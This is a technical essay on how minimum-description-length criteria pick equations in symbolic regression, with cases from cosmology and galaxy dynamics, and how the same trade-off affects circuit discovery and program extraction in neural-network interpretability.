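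Researchers still have to choose which formula on the front to believe. A five-node formula and a nine-node formula with slightly smaller error can both be on the front, and choosing between them requires deciding how much reduction in error justifies an extra node. Researchers have chosen by eye, fixed a complexity in advance, or checked where accuracy on held-out data starts to fall. Another popular rule is to choose the formula at the "elbow" of the front, where an extra node reduces error the most.

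Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, give a simple example in which the elbow rule fails. They generated data from a constant, 31, plus random noise, using three sample sizes and four noise levels. PySR, a widely used genetic program, ran with its default settings and chose something more complicated than a constant in all twelve cases. A constant is the simplest possible formula, so it is at the end of the front and can never be an elbow. A program that minimised description length chose the constant every time.

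### The description length of an equation

Description length supplies the missing rate of exchange by measuring both accuracy and complexity in nats. Using the two-part code (the formula plus its corrections), Bartlett and colleagues derive

L(D) = −log ℒ(θ̂) + k log n − (p/2) log 3 + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|)

with natural logarithms throughout. The first term is the length of the corrections. The likelihood, ℒ, is the probability that the formula assigns to the data when its parameters take their best-fitting values, θ̂. All the other terms describe the formula.

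The term k log n covers its structure. If a tree has k nodes and uses n distinct symbols, picking the symbol for each node takes log n nats. The power law above has five nodes and four distinct symbols (×, power, x and "parameter"), so its structure takes 5 log 4, or 6.93 nats. The sum of log cⱼ covers any whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 when x + x becomes 2x.

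The remaining terms give the number of nats needed to state the values of the p parameters. The sender can't transmit infinitely many decimal places, so each parameter is rounded to the nearest multiple of some step Δᵢ. Stating the number of steps takes log(|θ̂ᵢ|/Δᵢ) nats, and the sign takes another log 2. Larger steps shorten this part of the message but worsen the fit, and the best compromise is Δᵢ = √(12/Iᵢᵢ), where the Fisher information Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as the parameter moves away from its best value. Substituting this step into the formula produces the last sum and the term −(p/2) log 3. A parameter that has to be finely tuned therefore adds more to the length than one that can be stated roughly.

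The corrections grow in proportion to the number of measurements, while k log n stays the same. A complicated law that scores worse than a simpler one on a small data set can therefore score better on a larger one. Bartlett and colleagues call the method conservative for this reason, and say that one should hope to recover the true equation only when the data are good and plentiful enough.

### A bell curve recovered exactly

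The clearest success came on a standard benchmark of 100,000 points that lie exactly on an unknown curve. In the exhaustive search, the error dropped sharply at complexity 7, where the best formula was

y = θ₁θ₀^(x²)

with θ₀ = 0.60653 and θ₁ = 0.39894. These numbers match 1/√e and 1/√(2π) to about eight decimal places, which makes the formula the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. When Bartlett and colleagues put in the exact constants, the mean squared error fell to 3 × 10⁻³³, which is zero as far as the computer can tell.

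Most rival programs missed the bell curve. PySR and another program, DataModeler, each had 240 processor-hours, more than the roughly 150 that the exhaustive search needed. DataModeler eventually reached a similar error, but with a much more complicated formula that was not a bell curve. Desmond reports that only one of five rivals, a genetic program called Operon, found the bell curve, in a needlessly long form with complexity 11.

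Simplicity was useful here because it distinguished the bell curve from DataModeler's complicated imitation. But the benchmark mainly tested the search. The data had no noise, and no shorter formula came close to fitting them, so the researchers never had to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Bartlett and colleagues also mention that Lemos and four colleagues used symbolic regression to rediscover the laws of planetary motion from real observations of the paths of the Sun, planets and large moons.

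### The expansion of the universe

In the standard model of cosmology, the Friedmann equation gives the rate H at which the universe expands. It can be written as

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where θ₀ represents dark energy and θ₁ represents matter. The variable x is 1 + z, and z is the redshift, the fraction by which expansion has stretched light on its way to us. Light from earlier times has a higher redshift.

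Bartlett and colleagues ran their search separately on 32 estimates of H from "cosmic chronometers", galaxies whose ageing stars serve as clocks, and on measurements of 1,590 supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance. In both cases, a formula with complexity 5 had a shorter description than the Friedmann equation. The table gives the lengths in nats. Because of rounding, some totals differ from the sum of their parts in the last digit.

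| Data | Formula for H² | Corrections | Structure | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronometers | θ₀x² (shortest) | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Chronometers | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θ₀x^x (shortest) | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The Friedmann equation has seven nodes (complexity 7) if x³ is written as a power. The search had no symbol for 3, so it built x³ by repeated multiplication, and the table lists the resulting nine-node version. The seven-node version is only marginally shorter. Under the prior that the code implies, the gaps of 7.12 and 4.91 nats correspond to odds of about 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 against the Friedmann equation.

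The Friedmann equation fits both data sets better than the winning formula does. On the supernovae, its corrections are 4.33 nats shorter, but its structure and parameters take 9.25 nats more. Ranking by fit alone would not have chosen it either, since more than 800 formulas fitted the chronometer data better and more than 200 fitted the supernovae better. Ranking by description length, which also rewards simplicity, moved the equation much closer to the top, with its seven-node version coming 38th on the chronometer data and 34th on the supernovae.

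Bartlett and colleagues don't conclude that the accepted law is wrong. They explain that x^x happens to imitate it at low redshift. If matter makes up about a third of the energy in today's universe, as other observations indicate, the Friedmann equation is proportional to

1 + z + z² + ⅓z³

while x^x is close to 1 + z + z² + ½z³ when z is small. With the parameters fitted to the supernovae, the two predictions for H² differ by 2.5 per cent at a redshift of 0.5 and by 20 per cent at a redshift of 1. At a redshift of 3, the x^x formula gives a value almost twelve times as large. Most of the measurements are below redshift 1, where the two are hard to tell apart.

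The researchers generated artificial chronometer measurements from the Friedmann equation to find out how much data the search would need to recover it. With errors of 20 per cent, as in the real data, it took about 1,000 measurements for the equation to have the shortest description. Halving the errors reduced this to a few hundred, and with errors of 5 per cent, ten measurements were enough. With only 32 real measurements, the search would probably have rejected the Friedmann equation even if it were exactly true.

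### Galaxies and a missing limit

Galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain under Newton's laws. The standard explanation is dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), instead changes the laws of gravity or inertia at very low accelerations. It relates the acceleration that visible matter should cause, g_bar, to the observed acceleration, g_obs. At high accelerations the two are equal. Far below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, g_obs becomes proportional to the square root of g_bar.

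Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, searched for the best formula connecting g_obs and g_bar. They scored 22.4 million formulas, up to complexity 9, on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. Many had shorter descriptions than the standard MOND formulas. Most of the best ones made g_obs proportional to g_bar at high accelerations, roughly as MOND and Newton require. At low accelerations, very few followed the square-root law, and more often g_obs levelled off at a constant.

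This could have been evidence against MOND, so the researchers checked what the search would do if MOND were true. They generated mock data from a MOND formula, with the limited range and large uncertainties of the real measurements, and ran the search again. The preferred formulas still levelled off. Desmond reports that weighting each formula by the probability its description length implies gives a total probability of levelling off close to 1 for both the real and the mock data. The researchers also generated data that included another effect MOND predicts, the influence of a galaxy's surroundings on its internal motions, and again the search could not be expected to recover the correct limits.

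This is the clearest physics case in which a preference for short formulas coincided with losing a true limiting behaviour. The mock data were built to follow the square-root law, so a formula that levelled off certainly had the wrong limit. For real galaxies, nobody knows whether the law holds, so a formula without it may be correct. The program tried every formula up to its size limit, so bad luck in the search can't explain the error. The high probability makes the result more worrying, because a researcher who saw only the final ranking would have been almost sure of the wrong limit.

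The penalty on length may not be solely to blame. The measurements barely reach the accelerations where the square-root law would be obvious, and they are noisy there, so any method would have little evidence to work with. Desmond and colleagues conclude that these data alone can neither establish nor rule out law-like behaviour of the kind MOND predicts. Someone studying a neural network is better placed because they can run it on almost any input, whereas astronomers can only observe the galaxies that exist.

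### How much noise hides a true law?

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, calculated when a true law stops having the shortest description. They evaluated a known formula at N random points and added noise with standard deviation s. They then compared the true formula with what they call the trivial model, the one most probable before seeing the data. Under their prior, which reflects how often each operator appears in a collection of real equations, this is a formula with no operations, such as a constant.

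The true formula fits better but takes longer to state. Let v be the variance of its values over the range of the data, let p be its number of parameters, and let Δ be the extra length, in nats, that the prior gives its structure. On average, the two descriptions are equally long when

(N/2) log(1 + v/s²) = Δ + ((p − 1)/2) log N

The left side is what the true formula saves in corrections, and the right side is what it adds in structure and parameters. For samples of about 100 or more, and formulas that are not too complicated, the solution is approximately

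s ≈ √(vN / (2Δ + (p − 1) log N))

If the noise is greater than this, the constant has the shorter description. Suppose the true formula has three parameters, its structure takes 10 more nats to describe than the constant's, and v is 1. The first equation then gives a threshold of about 1.7 for 100 points and 3.5 for 400, so the true formula can have the shorter description even when the noise is larger than the variation it obscures. The threshold rises roughly with the square root of the sample size, so enough data will recover the true law for any finite amount of noise.

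The formula gives only an upper limit, because some other wrong model may beat the true one at a lower noise level. One experiment used 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula always had the shortest description when the noise was low. Another formula beat it on some data sets from a noise level of about 0.6, and on almost all of them above 2. Constants and other very simple formulas took over suddenly at about 3. The galaxy result fits this pattern. A formula that differs from the true law only at low accelerations loses much less accuracy than a constant would, so it takes less noise for its brevity to outweigh the loss.

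Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues argue that beyond the threshold no method can identify the true law from the data alone, though outside knowledge might still help. They also found that predictions there are nearly as accurate as possible, because noise that large accounts for almost all of the error. A constant then predicts new measurements about as well as the true law does, so a good average score on noisy data is weak evidence that a formula is the true one. Predictions were noticeably worse than the best possible only around the transition, where the search recovered the true formula from some data sets but not others.

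### Many formulas that fit almost equally well

According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, when noise is low, all the formulas with nearly the shortest description resemble the true one, so it matters little which one a researcher picks. Close to the transition, this group includes conflicting formulas for the same data. Statisticians call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo think that with real data a diverse Rashomon set is "the norm rather than the exception".

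In the supernova results, for example, the five best formulas have description lengths within 1.8 nats of one another. The third, θ₀|θ₁|^(−x), is only 0.83 nats longer than the first, which makes it a little under half as probable. Yet with their fitted parameters, the first predicts a value of H² at a redshift of 3 about eight times as large as the third does, a disagreement that reporting only the first would hide.

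Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend averaging over many formulas, weighted by their probabilities, when the aim is prediction. Desmond used this method to calculate the probability that g_obs levels off, but the mock galaxies show that averaging, too, can give a high probability to a wrong answer. *Are you sure?*, a survey by Reuter and de Franca (2026), finds that work on symbolic regression often doesn't address uncertainty explicitly because it concentrates on searching efficiently.

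### Which criterion picks the right formula?

*A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It tested six criteria on seven known functions. For each function, the researchers generated 100 training points with modest noise, then made 100 rival formulas by replacing a random part of the true one with a random expression. They refitted the parameters of every rival and ranked the whole pool by each criterion.

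One criterion was the error on the training data. The Akaike information criterion adds a penalty equivalent to one nat per parameter, and a corrected version adds slightly more in small samples. The Bayesian information criterion adds half of log N per parameter, which is 2.3 nats for 100 points. Minimum description length used the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, which also counts the structure of the equation. The last criterion estimated how much of each equation's fit came from fitting noise, by refitting the equation to many artificial data sets.

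Minimum description length did best overall. Its top-ranked formulas had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points for six of the seven functions. The true formula's average rank was 5.14 under minimum description length, 6.00 under BIC and 61.71 under training error. However, BIC ranked the true formula higher than minimum description length did on four of the seven functions. No criterion ranked the true formula first for any function.

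The design favoured criteria with strong penalties for complexity. The researchers kept a rival only if it fitted the training data better than the true formula did, so the main danger was choosing something too complicated. This excluded rivals like the one in the supernova case, a shorter formula that fitted slightly worse than the accepted law, so the comparison hardly tested whether a criterion chooses formulas that are too simple. The results for one function, a ratio of polynomials, hinted at this problem. Soltani and colleagues thought that minimum description length was too conservative there and may have penalised formulas that captured the function's complicated shape.

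The test points also came from the same intervals as the training points. A formula that behaved wrongly outside those intervals, like the ones that levelled off in the galaxy study, would not have been penalised. The researchers point out that they used only one noise level. They also gave most of the criteria the true noise level, which people working with real measurements seldom know.

Results from real data are less favourable. Soltani and colleagues cite a study by Ramlan and three colleagues that found no criterion reliable on all 20 real-world data sets it used. Criteria that emphasised accuracy often chose overly complicated formulas, while those that emphasised simplicity chose overly simple ones. Soltani and colleagues suggest that wrong assumptions about the noise, or the different way of producing candidate formulas, might explain why their own results differ.

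An earlier benchmark, in *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023), did include simpler competing formulas. It added heavy noise to five known functions and scored every formula up to complexity 8. Ranking by fit alone never put the true formula in the top two. Minimum description length generally did best and always recovered the simplest target, √x. For most of the other targets, it ranked the true formula first only with larger samples. PySR's elbow rule often couldn't rank the true formula at all because it was not on the Pareto front.

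### Learning what a plausible law looks like

The term k log n in the description-length formula acts as a crude prior. It assigns equal plausibility to sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) because they contain the same symbols the same number of times. A physicist would expect the sum and be surprised by the nested sines.

Bartlett and colleagues replaced this term with a prior learned from 161 scientific equations, most of them from physics textbooks. They used a simple language model, which predicts each symbol in a formula's tree from the symbol above it, much as other such models predict a word from the words before it. If a combination never appears in the collection, the model uses the symbol's overall frequency instead, so unfamiliar formulas still get a low, nonzero probability.

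With the new prior, formulas containing x^x disappeared from the top four for the supernova data, and the Friedmann equation, the accepted law, rose to fourth place. It was 1.72 nats behind the winner, a formula equal to (2x² + 1)/θ₀. The Friedmann equation was not in the training collection, so the model had not simply memorised it. The learned prior also favoured dividing by a parameter over multiplying by a parameter, by 0.41 nats in this case, although both forms describe the same curves.

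A prior has most influence when there are few data, as in the study of cosmic inflation, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion just after the Big Bang. In the simplest theories a field φ drives inflation, and the unknown is its potential, V(φ), which gives the field's energy at each value. There are dozens of published proposals but, as Desmond notes, effectively only three measured numbers with which to test them. Using the k log n prior, the exhaustive search selected

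V(φ) = exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

This equation has only six nodes and agrees with the measurements, but Desmond considers it unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics. With one of the two sets of operators he tried, well-known proposals ranked low. The Starobinsky model, for instance, ranked 1,272nd.

Desmond then trained the prior on a catalogue of almost all the published potentials. The winner became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with the other. He regards both as more reasonable and thinks they may have a physical basis. The measurements had not changed, so these potentials won because of the catalogue and the choice of operators. The learned prior makes the true potential easier to find if it resembles earlier proposals, but harder to find if it is unlike any of them.

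## How rare must a computation be before a short description leaves it out?

The search for a galaxy law lost the square-root limit because the few measurements that bore on it were noisy. For a neural network, a researcher can work out in advance how rare a computation must be before a search drops it. This depends heavily on whether the search totals its errors over all inputs or averages them. If it totals them, it will eventually include any computation with a fixed frequency and a rule of fixed length as inputs accumulate, but if it averages them, it may never do so. The trigger, component and equation in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

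### Listing exceptions or adding a clause

Suppose that a short rule predicts a network's yes-or-no output on n inputs, except for k of them. In a two-part code, the sender can list the exceptions or add a clause to the rule that predicts them. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k inputs from n, so the list takes log₂ C(n,k) bits. A clause of B bits that predicts all the exceptions therefore shortens the message when

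B < log₂ C(n,k)

The receiver also needs to know k. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) encodes k as a number of fixed length, which takes the same space whether k is 0 or 6, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the exceptions are the inputs that contain a trigger of four particular tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Naming one token takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, and naming four takes 62.4. With another 40 bits for the logic that looks for the tokens and reverses the output, the clause describing the exceptions is about 102 bits long. Among a million inputs, listing five exceptions individually takes 93 bits and listing six takes 110. The shortest message therefore leaves out the clause unless the trigger appears in at least six inputs.

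Six in a million is very rare, and the break-even frequency falls further as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs | Fewest exceptions that justify the clause | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4 | 1 in 250 million |

The required number of exceptions falls slightly because it takes more bits to point to one input among a billion than to one among 10,000. Meanwhile, a trigger with a fixed frequency turns up more often in a larger sample. One that occurs in every 100,000th input would appear about ten times in a million, which is more than enough. (Whether a sample contains the trigger at all is a separate problem.)

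The break-even count falls further if the network produces a token instead of a yes or no. The list then has to include the unexpected token for every exception, at 15.6 bits each, while a clause that always produces the same token includes it only once. For a million inputs, this lowers the break-even count from six to four.

More data cannot help when the data already include every possible input. The ten-input Boolean network had 1,024 possible inputs, and the short account "a differs from b" was wrong on four of them. Listing four inputs out of 1,024 takes 35 bits. Correcting them with AND, OR and NOT took eleven more operations. In a simple code, each operation has to name one of three operators and pick its inputs from at least ten available values, so the eleven take at least 87 bits. Minimum description length would therefore favor the short account with a list of exceptions, even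 with all 1,024 inputs in the data. In the richer language, which has operators for "differs from" and for checking that eight inputs are all 1, the correction takes two more operations, or about 17 bits, so the complete program is the shorter description.

A full two-part message still contains the four exceptions, because it includes the list of corrections. They disappear only when a researcher publishes the rule without the list.

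### A threshold on the average

Circuit searches usually have no such list. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, deletes an edge if deleting it raises the circuit's average KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, τ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, still presents ACDC as the way to automate circuit discovery, with KL divergence as its most common measure.

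Suppose a component connects to the rest of the circuit through a single edge. The model uses it on a share p of the prompts, and removing it adds D nats of divergence on each of those. This raises the average divergence by pD, so ACDC prunes the component when pD is below τ. If p is 0.0001, D is 10 and τ is 0.01, then pD is 0.001, a tenth of τ, and ACDC prunes the component. But on the prompts where the model uses the component, a divergence of 10 nats is large. If the full model is nearly certain of a token, the pruned model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

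Description length instead favors keeping the component. KL divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to transmit a token drawn from the full model's predictions, using a code designed for the circuit's predictions. Over a million prompts, keeping the component saves about 1,000 nats. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, so naming the component's edge takes at most ln 32,491, or 10.4 nats, which is about a hundredth of the saving.

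With enough data, the description-length rule includes the component, because the saving in message length, NpD, grows with the number of prompts N while the length of the edge's name stays the same. More data doesn't change the result under a threshold on the average saving, pD, because a larger sample only measures that average more precisely. A threshold of τ keeps an edge only if its total saving exceeds Nτ nats. With τ at 0.01, that is 10 nats for 1,000 prompts, close to what naming the edge requires, but 10,000 nats for a million. If description length is the standard, a threshold that is reasonable for 1,000 prompts is therefore about a thousand times too strict for a million.

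The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as the sample grows, to about 0.00001 for a million prompts and 0.000001 for ten million. Thresholds that low soon reach the limits of computer arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares circuit edge scores with more precise calculations on the same stored outputs. Numerical errors affected scores below about 0.000001, and so changed which of the weaker edges passed a threshold. In three of the four settings tested, 54 to 81 per cent of all edge scores were wrong. The paper also reports a far more accurate way to compute the scores, so this is partly a software problem. The running time is harder to avoid, because testing each of GPT-2 Small's edges on each of a million prompts would take more than 32 billion runs of the model.

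ACDC also compares each circuit with the previous one, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, a hundred components each handle a different rare case, and removing any one of them raises the average divergence by 0.001. ACDC can then remove all hundred, raising the average by 0.1, ten times the threshold.

Other circuit methods also trade size against average fit. *IBCircuit* (2026) learns which parts of a model to keep, using an adjustable weight on sparsity instead of ACDC's threshold. Hanna and colleagues fix the number of edges in advance and choose edges by score, so a rarely used component has to outrank commonly used ones to be included. Adding prompts from the same source can correct sampling error but does not otherwise improve its rank. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's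 performance. If every prompt contributed equally to the score, a circuit could reach 85 per cent by matching the model on 85 per cent of the prompts and failing completely on the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that an aggregate score can hide such failures on individual inputs.

### Small corrections to an equation

For an equation fitted to noisy measurements, the size of a rare effect matters even more than its frequency. Suppose the true law has a term that is active at 10 of 1,000 data points, where it shifts the result by one standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, omitting a shift of m standard deviations lengthens the corrections by an average of m²/2 nats per affected point. Omitting this term therefore adds an average of half a nat at each of the ten points, or 5 nats in all.

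In the description-length formula of Bartlett and colleagues, each symbol from a set of eight takes ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the correction term needs four extra symbols, they take 8.3 nats, about 3.3 more than the correction saves, so the formula favors the shorter, false equation. With the same proportion of affected points, the two equations would score equally at roughly 1,660 measurements. If the shift were two standard deviations, the correction would save 20 nats, and 1,000 points would be more than enough to favor the true equation.

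This calculation leaves out the correction's own coefficient, and including it makes the correction slightly harder to keep. With ten affected points, Bartlett and colleagues would round the coefficient in steps of 1.1 standard deviations of the noise, which is larger than the coefficient itself. When the step is larger than the coefficient, their method sets the coefficient to zero and recalculates the fit. This would remove the correction before anyone compared the two equations, unless it was active at more than twelve points or the noise happened to inflate its fitted value.

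Leaving out the correction is defensible here, because ten shifts no larger than the noise are weak evidence for a new term in a law of nature. But a network's outputs have no measurement noise, so the researcher has to decide how large an error counts as one unit. If the unit is ten times smaller, the same correction saves 500 nats, which is easily enough to keep it. The tolerance chosen for symbolic regression on a network can therefore determine whether a rare correction appears in the equation.

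### Rules that cover few cases

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in the 1980s while building decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by testing one attribute at a time, and each endpoint, or leaf, predicts a class. Quinlan and Rivest chose the tree with the shortest two-part description. They said explicitly that this rule treats dependencies "only represented in a few cases" as insignificant and leaves them out of the tree.

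Quinlan and Rivest's smallest example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for an unnamed activity. A tree with five leaves, which uses the outlook, humidity and wind, classifies all 14 correctly. Describing the tree takes 18.2 bits, and stating that each leaf has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. By the same method, a single leaf that classifies every morning as suitable takes about 16 bits, including the list of its five mistakes. The shortest description therefore leaves out the weather. Quinlan and Rivest accept this result because they wanted to classify new cases, and 14 mornings are too few to justify anything more elaborate.

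Quinlan and Rivest also tested the method on six larger data sets, building each tree from two-thirds of the cases and measuring errors on the rest. They compared it with C4, an established program that pruned its trees by a different rule. The two methods had similar error rates on most of the data sets, but on two, the trees with the shortest descriptions made many more errors than C4's. They thought those trees were probably too small. They then tried counting the exceptions more than once, minimising t + cd, where t is the length of the tree, d is the length of the exceptions and c is a whole number.

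| Data set | Method | Leaves | Errors on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | Shortest description (c = 1) | 15 | 17.9% |
| Endgame | Exceptions counted twice (c = 2) | 35 | 11.5% |
| Endgame | Exceptions counted eight times (c = 8) | 71 | 12.0% |
| Endgame | C4 | 62.6 | 13.6% |
| Prob-Disj | Shortest description (c = 1) | 17 | 20.5% |
| Prob-Disj | Exceptions counted twice (c = 2) | 45 | 13.5% |
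| Prob-Disj | Exceptions counted eight times (c = 8) | 69 | 13.0% |
| Prob-Disj | C4 | 42.6 | 14.9% |

On these two data sets, the shortest description left out structure that also held for new cases. Six data sets is a small sample, and Quinlan and Rivest had little theory to justify any value of c other than one. They suspected that their code for trees was wasteful, which would make every branch look more complicated than it was. A better code might have kept the missing branches without extra weighting. Quinlan later reported in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (1994) that a common way of applying the principle could give inaccurate theories, and that a simple additional bias helped. *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (1995) replaced that bias with a new code, which slightly improved accuracy over 25 real data sets.

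Counting the exceptions twice is equivalent to squaring the likelihood. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* instead handles misspecified models by raising the likelihood to a power below one. That reduces the weight of the data so that a method doesn't mistake noise for structure, whereas squaring increases the weight so that a method doesn't discard real structure as noise. Since a network's residual contains no noise, discarding real structure is the more relevant danger for an extracted algorithm, at least on the inputs the researcher has tested.

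There is still good reason to distrust rules that cover few cases. Many classifiers amount to a list of alternatives joined by "or", which logicians call disjuncts. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, reported that disjuncts covering only a few training examples are wrong much more often than the others. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of later research, reports that the pattern held across many data sets. In a classifier trained on voting records, the smallest disjuncts accounted for 20 per cent of the correct answers on test cases and more than 90 per cent of the errors.

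A search that keeps every rare clause it can find would therefore probably include many wrong ones. For the four-token trigger, six examples might fit several different clauses, such as one that needs all four tokens and one that needs only three. Such clauses are usually left out because nobody can get more examples. With a network, a researcher can test a suspected clause by writing new inputs that contain three of the tokens, or all four in another order, and seeing what the network does. The high error rate of small disjuncts is therefore a stronger reason to test a rare clause than to delete it.

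### Which quantities decide the outcome

When each affected input adds the same D nats of error, two inequalities cover most of these cases. If L is the length in nats of the rule or component, a search that minimises total description length keeps it when its frequency satisfies

p > L / (ND)

A search that applies a threshold to the average keeps it when

p > τ / D

For the component with a D of 10, which takes 10.4 nats to name, the first limit is about one in a million when there are a million prompts. The second limit is one in a thousand for any number of prompts.

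Under both rules, a larger effect, D, makes a short description more likely to include a rare computation, but some scores limit how large D can be. KL divergence has no upper limit. The usual measure for the task of predicting a later year is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, and removing a component can change that by at most 2. A component that matters on one prompt in 10,000 can therefore change the average by at most 0.0002, even if removing it flips the model's answer from certainly right to certainly wrong.

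A search may also leave out a component because removing it improves the score. When GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, some of its attention heads reduce its preference for the correct name. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it scored circuits by this preference, because deleting them raises the score. With KL divergence, which counts a change in either direction, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

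The length of the rule, L, matters only when the search counts it. A trigger made of four fixed tokens is easy to state, but one that depends on the topic or tone of a text might take 1,000 bits. The longer rule would then need to cover 66 exceptions in a million inputs to be worth including, compared with six for the short one. ACDC applies the same threshold to every edge, so whether it keeps a computation depends on how many edges the computation uses and whether each one passes the threshold on its own.

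Some program searches score a program by adding its number of conditions to the number of mistakes it makes. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading method of this kind for learning logical rules from examples. Under such a score, a clause with five conditions has to correct at least six mistakes to be kept, whether there are 100 inputs or a million. Because the score counts total mistakes, a rare clause can still be kept if there is enough data.

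The score fails when the examples are one-sided. If all of them are positive, the program with the best score answers "true" to everything, since it is as short as possible and makes no mistakes. Sharma and colleagues replaced the score with a full message length, which also includes the bits needed to specify which possible inputs are in the sample. A program that answers "true" to everything makes that part of the message long, because it doesn't narrow down the possible inputs. In 12 tests with different proportions of positive and negative examples, the full message length led to more accurate programs every time, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. On 30 standard tasks, there was no significant difference between the two scores.

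## Is the shortest extracted program the one the network runs?

A program can reproduce a network's outputs without following the network's steps. Researchers have extracted programs that probably describe those steps, mostly from small networks that they trained or designed to be readable. But they have also found networks for which many programs pass the same tests, and networks that use a longer method than the task requires.

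### From recurrent networks to Python code

Michaud and colleagues tested their program extractor, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), on 62 tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last five entries of a list. It produced a perfect program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model of the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

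MIPS starts by looking for the smallest recurrent network that can learn the task. Five numbers define the network's shape: the size of its hidden state, and the width and depth of the two subnetworks that update the state and produce the output. MIPS orders about 75 million possible shapes and trains five networks of each shape it tries. It moves up the order until a network makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples, then goes back to look for a smaller shape that also works.

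Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give identical outputs, because one part of a network can stretch or rotate the hidden state and another part can undo the change. MIPS picks a set with tidy numbers and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Without this step, the program for summing the last five entries starts its variables at values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with mixtures of one another. With it, the program keeps the last five entries in five variables and adds them up.

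MIPS then converts the hidden states into bits or integers. If the states form a grid, it computes the spacing and represents each state as a list of integers. If they form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, it assigns each cluster a string of bits. There are 24 ways to label four clusters and 40,320 ways to label eight, and MIPS keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

Finally, it looks for formulas that generate the resulting lookup tables. For bits, it writes the table as an OR of ANDs, which is always possible. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes the table as a function of how many inputs are 1 and returns the shorter of the two. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then brute-force symbolic regression, which returns the simplest match.

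Simplicity therefore affects the choice of network, the rounding, the labelling and the formula. These choices carry different risks. Labelling only names the states. For binary addition, all 24 labellings describe the same four states and the same transitions between them, and the shortest program uses one bit for the output digit and one for the carry. The claim that the network stores a carry bit therefore rests partly on the preference for short programs. The arrangement of the four clusters can support the claim independently if they form a parallelogram with the carry changing along one pair of sides. Michaud and colleagues saw parallelograms in some networks, but in others the arrangement looked more random.

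Rounding can change what the network computes. Suppose a weight of 0.008 becomes zero. This hardly matters when the weight multiplies an input of 1, but with an input of 100 it removes 0.8 from the sum, enough to change an answer that the program rounds to a whole number. If such large inputs are rare, a test on typical inputs may not reveal the change.

The choice of formula is safer, because MIPS considers only formulas that match the whole table. When it misread the hidden states and put the wrong integer in a few entries, it failed to find a formula. Michaud and colleagues point out that a person could see the intended rule in such a table. A search that tolerated a few errors might also find the rule, but it could not distinguish a misread state from a real exception in the network.

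The extracted program describes only the smallest network that the researchers managed to train, and a larger network trained on the same task might work differently.

Michaud and colleagues also discarded every task on which no network reached 100 per cent accuracy. On the remaining tasks, the network and the intended rule agreed on every test example, so any correct program would have matched the network's answers on those examples. Even a batch of 65,536 random examples could miss a rare disagreement.

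For binary addition, the researchers also used Dafny, a program-checking tool, to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. To extend it to the network, someone would have to show that the hidden state always stays close to one of the four clusters, however long the input.

### A transformer designed for extraction

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to convert into code because their internal features overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a restricted version, the Discrete Transformer. Its working memory is a list of separate numbers, and each new result is appended to the list instead of being added to the numbers already there. Each attention head can only copy a number from some position in the sequence. Small subnetworks do the arithmetic,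 usually on two numbers at a time. During training, the network's choices of what to copy and combine gradually change from weighted mixtures to single selections.

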